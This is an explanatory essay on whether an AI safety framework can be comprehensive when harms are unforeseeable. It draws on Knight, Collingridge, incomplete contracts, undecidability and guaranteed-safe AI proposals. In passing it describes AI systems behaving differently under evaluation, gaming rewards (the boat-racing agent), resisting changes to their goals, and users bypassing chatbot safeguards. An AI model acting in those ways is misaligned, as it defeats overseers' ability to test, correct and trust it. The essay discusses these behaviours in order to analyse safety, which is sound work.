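# Can a comprehensive safety framework for transformative AI be designed when some future harms cannot be foreseen?

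## What would a comprehensive safety framework have to do?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the term roughly this meaning in 2016, though he also included changes comparable to the agricultural revolution and changes larger than either. Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four published definitions, finds them all somewhat ambiguous, and proposes distinguishing three levels of change. A technology can permanently change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war; spread through most of an economy, as electricity did; or set off sustained growth, as the Industrial Revolution did.

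They argue that the change is "practically irreversible" at every level, meaning that no group, however motivated, could reverse it with the knowledge and resources it has. Some of the harms that come with such a change may be irreversible too, because nobody could undo them or compensate for them afterwards. A safety framework could not handle those harms by the ordinary method of fixing mistakes once they show up.

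A safety framework is a set of rules and procedures, adopted by a company or imposed by law, for finding, limiting and responding to harms from AI. For example, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capabilities that could let a model do severe damage, and sets out security and release measures for models that come close to having them. The European Union's AI Act, among other things, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks.

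People disagree widely about whether any such framework could be comprehensive when some harms are hard to foresee and others may be impossible to foresee. This is partly because they differ over what foresight would involve and what "comprehensive" means.

### From risk to unknown unknowns

The usual starting point is the distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. A fire insurer does not know which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many will out of many thousands, so it can treat the losses as a fixed cost. Knight called this statistical probability and distinguished it from the *a priori* probability of dice, which anyone can calculate without keeping records. He was mainly interested in uncertainty, a third kind of case in which there is no valid basis for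 grouping instances. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can estimate how it will turn out, and even how far he trusts his estimate, but the situation is so nearly unique that he cannot use a record of similar decisions to work out how often he will be wrong.

Both kinds occur with AI. A hospital might use software to look for fractures in X-rays, having checked it on ten thousand images from its own patients. It knows the miss rate and can plan around it, so this is risk. The chance that a newly released model will help some group produce a pandemic pathogen is different. The harm is familiar, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) lists making such pathogens widely accessible among the dangerous capabilities that outside auditors should look for. But nobody has a long run of comparable releases in which to count the disasters.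 An expert may still say "two percent", and Knight thought people form such numbers and act on them all the time. His objection was that no record supports the number the way a record of fires supports an insurance premium. He also admitted that the difference is one of degree, because almost everything new resembles something else.

Deep uncertainty goes further than the uncertainty faced by Knight's manufacturer, who at least knew how factories make money. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, applies the term where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects causes to effects, the probabilities, or the value of the possible outcomes. Human loss of control over autonomous AI systems is a harder case than the manufacturer's, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a lack of consensus about exactly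 how the extreme risks arise. One researcher may expect ordinary training to produce systems that resist being shut down, while another rejects that account from its first step. Averaging their two probabilities would settle very little, because they disagree about how training shapes AI systems. A third person might agree with the first about the facts and still want to go ahead, because she puts more weight on the diseases that AI might help to cure. In such cases, RAND recommends looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures even though it may not be the best in any of them.

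An unknown unknown is a possible harm that decision-makers have not thought of and so have not assessed. Knight never said explicitly whether his concept of uncertainty included such cases. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a working paper on financial crises, Barth and Schreft (2025) read him as implying that the possible events are known and only their probabilities are unknown. They add a category for events that nobody had conceived to be possible, and call the large ones "black swans", a term the writer Nassim Taleb made popular.

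Unknown unknowns are hard to illustrate, because a harm stops being one once somebody writes it down as an example. But one can still describe where such harms might come from. Bengio and colleagues report that unforeseen capabilities appear as developers build larger models, and that people often discover them only after release. A harm that depended on an ability nobody knew the model had would not have been on anyone's list when the model was released.

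A harm can be unknown to some people and known to others. Taleb pointed out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for most people but not for the men who planned them. Barth and Schreft wanted a definition that did not vary with the observer, so they based theirs on the common understanding of the time. Under their definition, an event can be a black swan even if somebody had imagined it, provided people had badly misunderstood what it would mean. This includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which Taleb called a white swan, an event that was certain to come. For judging a safety framework, it seems more useful to ask what the decision-makers had thought of, because they can change that. A harm unknown to a company's safety team may be well known to a virologist or a bank regulator, whom the team can consult. There may also be harms that no living person could have told the team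 about, and consultation would not reveal those.

### Why "irreducible" is a disputed word

More research would reduce some of this uncertainty. Writers on statistics and machine learning call uncertainty from missing knowledge "epistemic" and uncertainty from chance in the process itself "aleatoric". Textbooks commonly describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, though the second claim is less certain than it looks.

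Someone who knew the exact physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, so even this standard example of pure chance can be reclassified as missing knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model may reveal structure in what another model treats as irreducible noise. Knight had already worried about this. He imagined two men betting on an urn of red and black balls. One knows only that both colours are there, so he has to treat red as an even chance. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black and puts the chance of red at 75 percent. Someone with complete knowledge of the draw would not need a probability at all. Knight wondered whether one should therefore separate necessary ignorance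 from ignorance that merely happens to be the case, reached what he called a logical impasse, and in the end leaned towards the view that some things really are indeterminate.

Modern specialists have not agreed either. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in chatbots, describes a statistician who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. The line will never fit exactly, however many data points she collects. One school calls the remaining error irreducible because even the best straight line has it, while another calls it reducible because she could have used a curve. The choice of label matters because people stop spending money on whatever they have labelled irreducible. A third view, which the paper traces to the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that practitioners use the labels only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to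 reduce.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small construction that bears closely on AI and can be put in terms of a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. In room 0, every measurement is a fresh coin toss, unrelated to the hidden coin. In room 1, a measurement shows the hidden coin. All the data come from room 0, but the task is to predict what a measurement in room 1 would show. A million readings from room 0 leave the uncertainty at one full bit, where it started, while a single reading from room 1 removes it all. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because anyone who knows the hidden coin has none of it, yet no amount of the available data reduces it.

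Young then supposes that each reading from room 1 is wrong with probability ε. After k readings, the remaining uncertainty is at most (2√(ε(1−ε)))^k, measured in nats (a fair coin toss has 0.69). If one reading in ten is wrong, the bound is 0.6^k, which falls below one hundredth after ten readings. Readings from room 0 still don't reduce the uncertainty. If only a small share η of the readings come from room 1, the data barely reduce the uncertainty until the number of readings approaches 1/η. For a situation that makes up one case in a million, a tester learns almost nothing from ten thousand tests. Young concludes that nobody can call an uncertainty reducible or irreducible without specifying which observations are available to them.

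Young's theorems concern statistical predictors, so applying them to AI policy is an analogy, though a fairly close one. Bengio and colleagues warn that advanced systems might behave differently when under evaluation. A model might pass every test in the same way whether or not it would do harm once released. The tests are then room 0, and adding more of them would not show whether the model is harmful. Release would open room 1, but if the harm is irreversible, nobody should accept that way of finding out. A method for reading a model's inner workings might open room 1 before release, and Bengio and colleagues list such methods among the research that AI needs.

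It is therefore sensible to define irreducible uncertainty relative to a decision, as uncertainty that no research done before the decision could remove. The same doubt can then be irreducible for a company that releases a model next month and reducible for one that waits five years. Irreducible uncertainty defined this way differs from deep uncertainty, although Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, treats the two as the same. Kwakkel gives three sources of deep uncertainty: limits to prediction in complex systems, stakeholders who see the problem differently, and systems that keep changing and that nobody can ever completely understand. Research may not reduce the limits to prediction, but stakeholders might settle their differences by negotiation, and experts who disagree about a mechanism sometimes reach agreement after a good experiment.

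### Three senses of "comprehensive"

"Comprehensive" could mean that the framework lists every serious harm. It could mean that for every serious harm, listed or not, some measure would prevent or limit it. Or it could mean that the framework's designers can show in advance that no serious harm will occur.

People easily confuse listing harms, covering them, and guaranteeing against them. A framework might list the loss of human control but not cover it, because it contains no measures against it. Coverage is also weaker than a guarantee, because the measures may only limit some harms, and a framework might cover every harm without anyone being able to prove that it does.

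A safety framework can cover harms without a complete list of them, as fire protection in a large building does. The architect does not know whether a fire will start from a frayed cable, a cigarette, or a type of battery not yet invented, but sprinklers respond to heat from any source, and fire exits let people out in every case. These are layered safeguards, meaning several protections in series, so that people come to harm only if all of them fail. An earthquake might break the water main and jam the doors, which engineers call a common-cause failure because one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Every building has some residual risk, which is the danger that remains when all the safeguards are in place.

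The building example shows only that safeguards can cover unlisted causes of a familiar kind of harm, which is an important limit when applying it to AI. The architect cannot list every cause of fire, but builders have centuries of experience of how fires hurt people, and sprinklers work because all fires produce heat. Sprinklers do nothing about carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. Covering an unfamiliar kind of harm is harder, and depends on whether its instances would share a feature that a safeguard can act on, as fires share heat.

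Barth and Schreft are more ambitious for finance. They argue that regulators who think of a crisis as a rare event with a small known probability will put their effort into better prediction, but that if they accept that the next one may be something nobody has conceived of, they will build resilience, the ability to take a shock without fatal damage. They suggest doing this with automatic stabilizers, buffers and backstops. A bank's capital, for example, is a buffer that absorbs losses whether they come from mortgages or from something no one has thought of, until it runs out. The proposal is well reasoned, though Barth and Schreft say that many questions about building resilience remain open.

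### What a call for a comprehensive plan asks for

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and 24 co-authors promised a "comprehensive plan" that combines technical research with governance. The co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They ask large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety at the time.

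On the governance side, they want requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Regulators would require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development. Governments would be ready to license the most capable systems or halt work on them. Until the rules are complete, companies would publish "if-then" commitments stating the measures they will take if they find a given dangerous capability.

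The framework relies heavily on the safety case, an idea borrowed from aviation, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, in which the developer identifies hazards, describes the protections and models what could happen. The developer carries the burden of proof, so regulators can act without first showing that a system is dangerous.

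A comprehensive safety framework would not have to guarantee safety. The paper asks developers to show that their plans keep risks "within acceptable limits", which allows some residual risk, and it acknowledges that we do not know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. It also says a safety case should show that systems will not cross certain red lines, but this covers only the lines someone has drawn. The paper does not claim to list every possible harm. It says that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so it calls for large safety margins. Incident reporting and the power to halt development would help against harms that nobody had named, provided that someone noticed them in time.

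Coverage is the closest fit, though several parts of the plan still depend on lists of anticipated problems. An if-then commitment needs a specified trigger, and a safety case addresses the hazards its writers identified. The plan is never described as providing complete coverage, and "comprehensive" may mean little more than "broad".

Those who say a comprehensive framework is impossible tend to mean a complete list of harms, since they argue that nobody can write down a harm that nobody has thought of. Often they also mean a guarantee of safety, and move from "the list is incomplete" to "safety cannot be assured". Those who defend the idea tend to mean that the framework's measures would cover even harms missing from the list, and many of them would accept both of those statements. To refute them, a sceptic would have to show that some serious harm is likely to get past every measure, not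 just that it was missing from the list. The defenders have to explain how they could know that their measures cover harms they cannot describe.

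## Why might unknown harms make a complete framework impossible?

The sceptic's argument takes four lines:

1. A complete safety framework must address every serious harm.
2. To address a harm, people must first identify it.
3. There are serious harms that nobody can identify in advance.
4. Therefore no safety framework is complete.

The conclusion follows if "address" means the same thing throughout. If addressing a harm means naming it and planning for it, premise 2 is true by definition, and the argument is about whether a framework can list every harm. If it means preventing or limiting a harm, whether or not anyone has named it, the argument is about whether a framework can cover every harm. Premise 2 then needs defending, because sprinklers put out fires whose causes no architect imagined.

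In practice, organisations mostly identify harms before acting on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standards and divides the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A team that goes through these stages in order cannot analyse or mitigate a risk until somebody identifies it. Good practice is to repeat the process, so the team can still identify a missed harm later, provided the harm leaves time for another round.

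Regulators also tend to identify harms first and then choose controls. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk-based AI regulation assumes people can list the harms and match controls to them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, defines systemic risk by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. If no reasonable person would foresee a harm, that wording, on its face, covers it only after it has happened.

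### Why some harms might escape every list

Premise 3 needs indirect support, because nobody can give an example of an unknown unknown. Some sceptics turn to computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot compute, but support more often comes from how AI systems and their surroundings behave. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) treats AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact in ways that make it hard to infer the behaviour of the whole from knowledge of the parts.

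Developers can predict a new model's training loss fairly well. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it guesses the next piece of text. It falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power, meaning that each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about the same factor. But developers cannot tell from the loss which tasks the model will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT-3 differed from earlier models mainly in size, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples, which Kolt and colleagues call a qualitatively new ability. They also cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to remain beyond AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 percent of them, up from 2 percent for earlier models.

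GPT-3 is the better example for the sceptic. Tao misjudged the timing, but he had the ability in mind, and a benchmark already existed to measure it. GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples is closer to something nobody had listed. Neither ability is a harm, though, so the sceptic also has to assume that some surprising ability will permit serious damage of a kind nobody had considered. That seems plausible, but it is an inference from past surprises, most of which were harmless.

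CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, compares testers to people hunting for Easter eggs without knowing how many there are. If a model doesn't lie in any of a hundred tests, the testers know only that it did not lie in those situations. They also cannot tell how many other abilities they never thought to test. Two researchers found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat the meaningless string "SolidGoldMagikarp", instead defined the word "distribute", a behavior no tester would have thought to list in advance. The article also reports that large models mostly improve gradually as they grow, with sudden jumps being the exception.

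Other surprises may come from connections between systems that each work as intended. An algorithm that estimates house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into its next estimates. Kolt and colleagues expect new feedback loops as developers use AI models to check the safety of other AI models, and they think nobody will be able to forecast exactly how those loops will run. Failures can also cascade, as when a power cut brings down parts of the internet, which causes further power cuts. Many products now run on the same few underlying models, so one flaw can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and colleagues also imagine AI systems controlling the water that cools AI data centres, so that a single fault could spread far beyond the system where it began.

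The Morris worm of 1988 is an early case of a cascade in computing. A graduate student accidentally released a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and within a day it had stopped a tenth of the early internet. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, no agency was watching for such an event because nobody had considered it plausible. The US government's defence research agency set up the first computer emergency response team afterwards. Some specialist may well have worried about such an event, but the people responsible for the network had made no preparations, which is what matters for judging a framework.

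How many such harms count as unidentified depends on how specifically they are described. A framework could list "a fault spreads from an AI system into the power grid", because that harm is already described in print, although the route a particular fault will take is not. A list with the single entry "anything that seriously hurts people" would be complete but useless. If every entry had to be an exact chain of events, no technology would ever have had a complete list. Premise 3 is therefore interesting only for descriptions detailed enough to act on. At that level of detail, it still seems likely to be true of transformative AI, because the system and many of its connections are new.

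Other harms depend on how people and institutions respond. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds three types of risk especially hard to manage: those that work through newly identified mechanisms, those that depend heavily on social and political responses, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. Transformative AI seems to fit all three descriptions. Commercial pressure is one social response that may lead companies to use AI in high-stakes settings without enough protection.

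A framework also changes how the companies it regulates behave. Paz argues that they learn to design around regulatory categories. They may split a high-risk system into modules, rebrand it, or pass the risk to customers, so that harm falls in the areas the regulator monitors and rises elsewhere. Paz derives this from the general theory of complex systems, and how often it happens is an empirical question. But if it happens at all, a list of harms describes conditions before companies adapted to it.

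### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave an older argument for similar pessimism. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it has or will have them and can still change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

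Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, governments and manufacturers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution cars would cause or the harm from lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but changing the car meant changing many other things that had come to depend on it. Collingridge called this growing interdependence entrenchment. The philosopher Croy (1996) restates the argument as a formal dilemma in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People can try to control a technology by predicting its effects early, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, or by reacting to its effects as they appear, which fails because the technology has become too hard to change.

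Collingridge's claim about early ignorance is broader than premise 3. Somebody in 1908 may well have complained about exhaust fumes, but Collingridge needed only to claim that nobody knew enough to justify controlling the car. His dilemma therefore covers harms that people suspect but cannot demonstrate, as well as harms that nobody has imagined. It applies to more harms than the sceptic's argument does, though Collingridge claims less about each one.

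The historical record in *Social Control of Technological Risks* refutes Collingridge's dilemma if it is read as proof that societies cannot control technology. The article finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks remarkably well, and it sorts the successes into three types. Some risks came from scientific research itself rather than from technology deployed later. Others came from new technologies that did damage in familiar ways. A factory with a new process, for example, still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists already know what those do. In the remaining cases, engineers did not fully understand how disaster could happen but built in heavy precautions anyway. Nuclear power was Collingridge's leading example of a technology that people could not control. Its worst civilian accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and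 projections add some 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

These successes offer limited reassurance about AI. In the nuclear case, people knew what the harm would be, a release of radiation, but were uncertain about how it could happen. A few technically competent organisations ran the plants, which made it easier to monitor them and share lessons between them. Regulators of ordinary pollution usually acted late and then caught up. The article notes that this counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly before the rules arrive.

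Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless either. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he thought people could learn from earlier decisions of the same kind even when they knew little about the new technology. In high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, he found the same warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A planner can check for these without having any particular harm in mind. So although Collingridge largely accepted that early prediction fails, he thought people could do something about a harm before they had identified it.

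### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long faced a similar problem with contracts. Suppose a factory owner hires a manager. Ideally she would write what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the manager's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. People can almost never write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons that scholars have given since the 1970s. The parties may fail to think of some circumstances, which the economist Oliver Williamson attributed to bounded rationality, the limits on what people can foresee and work out. They may decide that remote cases aren't worth thinking through. The contract may also depend on facts that a court could never verify. Even contracts that look complete have gaps. If a farmer promises 100 pounds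 of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means that he must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that AI designers face the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function R′(s, a), which scores action a in situation s. She wants it to match R(s, a), the value people actually place on that action in that situation. She can compare the two only in situations she has thought of, but the system pursues R′ in every situation it encounters. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

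A well-known example in the paper concerns a robot that carries boxes across a room. Its designer trains it in an empty room with a reward, R′, of one point per box. Later someone puts a vase in its path. If the robot can move ten boxes an hour by driving through the vase and nine by going around it, it drives through, because R′ counts only boxes. R, which reflects what the owner values, favors going around if the vase is worth more to the owner than one box. A designer who thinks of vases can add a penalty for breaking them, but that penalty won't protect a cat that walks into the room.

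*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models, where a complete contract would have to give the right reward for every possible pair of question and answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 fragments long. That number alone proves little, because a short rule such as "never reveal a password" can cover an enormous number of answers. The problem is that a short rule can give the wrong result in a case its author did not consider.

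Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the misspecification of rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If designers cannot write a complete reward function for one robot in one room, people designing a safety framework can hardly expect to write one for transformative AI. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as the start of a design problem. Economies run on incomplete contracts, and economists have studied what makes them work.

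One solution is to settle who decides when the contract does not cover a situation. Economists including Oliver Hart showed that it can be better to give ownership to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more to the joint profit. Another solution is to leave gaps deliberately. Parties who expect to learn more may write a short contract now and plan to renegotiate it, or leave a court to fill in the rest. Law and custom also add implied terms to contracts. A human mover paid by the box walks round the vase, although her contract does not mention it, because she knows that if she broke it she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Kolt and colleagues favour something similar in AI regulation. They think rules meant to cover every contingency are bound to fall short, and that open-ended standards, which leave regulators some discretion, may work better.

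The same literature also gives a reason to be wary of making the list longer. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strongly rewarding measurable work may draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test results gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a flat salary. By analogy, a law that heavily penalised failure on twenty listed hazards might leave a developer's safety team no time to look for a twenty-first, which would make the incomplete framework worse than it looks.

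Some remedies for incomplete contracts may not carry over to AI. A court fills a gap after the event, usually by awarding money, which is little use if the harm is irreversible or has destroyed the court. Implied terms work because people know the customs and fear the penalties. A current language model can very probably explain why one should not break a vase, but it would also have to act on that knowledge when nobody was checking. Renegotiation may be the weakest remedy. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss systems that could resist changes to their goals, and suggest that designers might have to "buy out" such a system by giving it a reason to accept a new reward function. They call these ideas speculative.

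### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is acceptable as a definition, but the standard it sets may not be worth meeting. The work on contracts shows that people sometimes do better with an incomplete agreement even when they could write a complete one, because they expect to know more later. An incomplete framework can also still be useful. Suppose, for illustration, that listed harms make up 80 percent of the danger and a framework halves them. It then removes 40 percent of the danger, whatever the list omits. This figure assumes, however, that the harms can be added together. If the unlisted 20 percent contains the irreversible harms, a society might reasonably care more about that part than about the rest.

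Premise 3 is hard to prove but even harder to deny, given the record of surprises. Still, the sceptic does not need a claim as strong as "cannot". As Young's point about reducible uncertainty suggests, whether anyone can identify a harm depends on the observations available before the decision. The sceptic needs only the claim that people will in fact fail to identify some serious harm in time. A weaker premise, that nobody can tell when a list of harms is complete, is easier to defend. Like the egg hunters, a safety team that had found everything would have no way to know that it had. A regulator deciding how much to rely on the list would then be in much the same position as if something were missing.

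The argument is strong against anyone who promises a complete list of harms, but as an argument against complete coverage it depends on premise 2, which is false as a general statement. For example, a company can release a model to a few thousand users before releasing it to millions, without having decided what might go wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives protecting regulators against unknown unknowns as one reason to value the Act's duty to report serious incidents. The developer has to recognise an incident, but nobody has to have predicted it. Layered safeguards may also protect against unpredicted harms when they limit what a system can do at all.

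### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can give up premise 2 as a general statement and still defend it for the worst harms. Nearly all measures that don't require identifying a harm in advance depend on somebody noticing trouble, having time to respond, and being able to undo the damage. A cautious release gives little protection against a harm that takes five years to show, or against a system that behaves well until it has millions of users. Being able to switch a system off helps little if the system can prevent it. The harms that people most want a framework to stop are likely to be sudden, hidden or irreversible, and general measures are weakest against such harms.

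Croy raised a related objection to Collingridge. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend and on what. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody thought to look for it or had the means to measure it. Croy argued that Collingridge's advice to choose the most correctable path therefore gave no guidance unless people could make some predictions about which mistakes would be serious, and that if they knew nothing, they might as well choose a path at random.

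Not building a system prevents every harm it could do, known or unknown, but it also gives up all the benefits and does not stop anyone else from building one. Less drastic measures usually require some idea of the harm they are meant to prevent. The sceptic's revised premise would be that people need to know at least roughly what kind of harm to expect if they are to protect themselves from the worst harms through sacrifices they are willing to make.

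This is more plausible than the original premise, but accepting it concedes a lot. Knowing roughly what kind of harm to expect requires much less than identifying the harm, and Croy himself thought that most technologies fall somewhere between full knowledge and complete ignorance. An engineer in 1990 could not foresee every effect of electric cars, but could foresee far more than anyone in 1908 could about cars. The revised premise is also an empirical claim about how strong real safeguards are. A general safeguard that had stopped a severe, fast-moving harm its designers never had in mind would be a counterexample.

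## Can mathematical proof rule out harms that nobody has listed?

A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has checked. It can show, for example, that the sum of any two even numbers is even. If a developer could prove in the same way that an AI system never does serious harm, the proof would cover harms that nobody has listed, and the framework would be comprehensive in the third sense, a guarantee. One group of researchers argues that the theory of computation rules out any general method for producing such proofs, while another wants developers to build AI systems that come with them.

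### From the halting problem to harm

The argument that proof cannot rule out unlisted harms starts with a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing asked whether one program could determine which will happen for every program and every input. Suppose somebody had written such a program, called Halt. They could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halt outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halt outputs about it, so Halt is wrong about at least one program. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no program always finishes with the right answer.

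Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extended the result to harm. They suppose a checker exists, Harm(R, D), that can always tell whether running program R on input D would harm humans. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which runs any given program T on an input I and, if T halts, executes HarmHumans(). Running T itself harms nobody, because T only calculates and has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. Applying the checker to HaltHarm would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

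They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every possible superintelligent machine, meaning block a program if it would do harm and allow it otherwise. Using a more powerful AI as the checker would not remove this limit. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) notes that even a machine that could decide whether any ordinary program halts could not decide this for machines like itself, because Turing's argument applies to those machines too.

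However, the harm in this proof is known in advance. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine has an explicit operation, HarmHumans(). The checker fails because it cannot always predict whether a program will reach that operation. The theorem therefore does not support the sceptic's claim that some harms will be missing from every list, but it is a separate reason to doubt safety guarantees.

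### Proofs about particular systems

The theorem shows that no checker can be right about every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Engineers have also proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. A regulator could approve only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject some safe programs, but their developers could try to rewrite them in a form that is easier to prove safe.

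Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, works for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They deny that it can help with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs an unrestricted programming language and takes the state of the world as its input. But computability theory does not establish this claim about what useful AI must be like.

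In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers can build systems from parts already proved to behave properly. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input and check every output. This is impractical even for an input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, which has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. More practically, they suggest adding a "judge" program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's test, whatever the network produces.

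The filter works only if the network finishes running, and an AI agent might not. Developers build agents by calling a language model repeatedly in a loop, which may never end. Melo and colleagues solve this by adding a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly finds that agent safety is decidable under a particular set of constraints, but that lifting any one of them makes it undecidable.

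Even with a counter, somebody has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues call the main practical difficulty. If the judge approves everything its writers did not think to forbid, it offers no protection against unlisted harms. A judge that approves only outputs known to be harmless is safer, but its writers then have to know which outputs those are.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any formal system rich enough to describe a fully general AI will contain true statements about the AI's safety that nobody can prove within that system. Some safe AIs may therefore never be certified as safe, but the argument does not show that the AI somebody wants to build is one of them.

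### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the most developed plan for building AI systems with proofs of safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They think testing alone is inadequate for dangerous systems, and point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. They compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

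Their proposal has three components. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It need not describe everything, but it must predict the results of a given output in enough detail for people to say which are acceptable, and it must represent its own uncertainty. The second is a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. It can range from a hand-written rule about one narrow property to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context.

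The verifier then has to show that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. Ideally it produces a proof, but it may instead put an upper limit on the probability of failure. It may take a powerful AI to find a proof, but people can check it with only a few hundred lines of code that they can write themselves, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI that found it.

### A pump that never exceeds its limit

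An invented example shows what such a proof achieves. A hospital pump gives a painkiller once an hour, and doctors consider up to 50 mg in the body safe. In the world model, 80 percent of the drug remains after each hour. If the body contains x mg after one dose and the next dose is u mg, it then contains 0.8x + u mg. The specification is that the amount in the body never exceeds 50 mg. An AI chooses the doses, but a simple controller reduces any dose larger than 50 − 0.8x mg to that amount.

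If x is at most 50, the next amount is at most 0.8x + (50 − 0.8x), which is 50. A patient who starts with none of the drug in her body therefore never goes over the limit. This proof holds for every sequence of doses that the AI could request, so it rules out an overdose even if somebody has hacked the AI or it has gone wrong in a way that nobody imagined.

Now suppose the patient also takes a new sleeping pill, and nobody knows that the two drugs together can stop a person's breathing once there are 30 mg of the painkiller in the body. The pump keeps the amount at 50 mg, as the specification allows, and she dies. The world model was accurate and the proof is still valid. But the specification used "at most 50 mg" as a proxy for "the patient comes to no harm", and once she took the pill, an amount within that limit could kill her.

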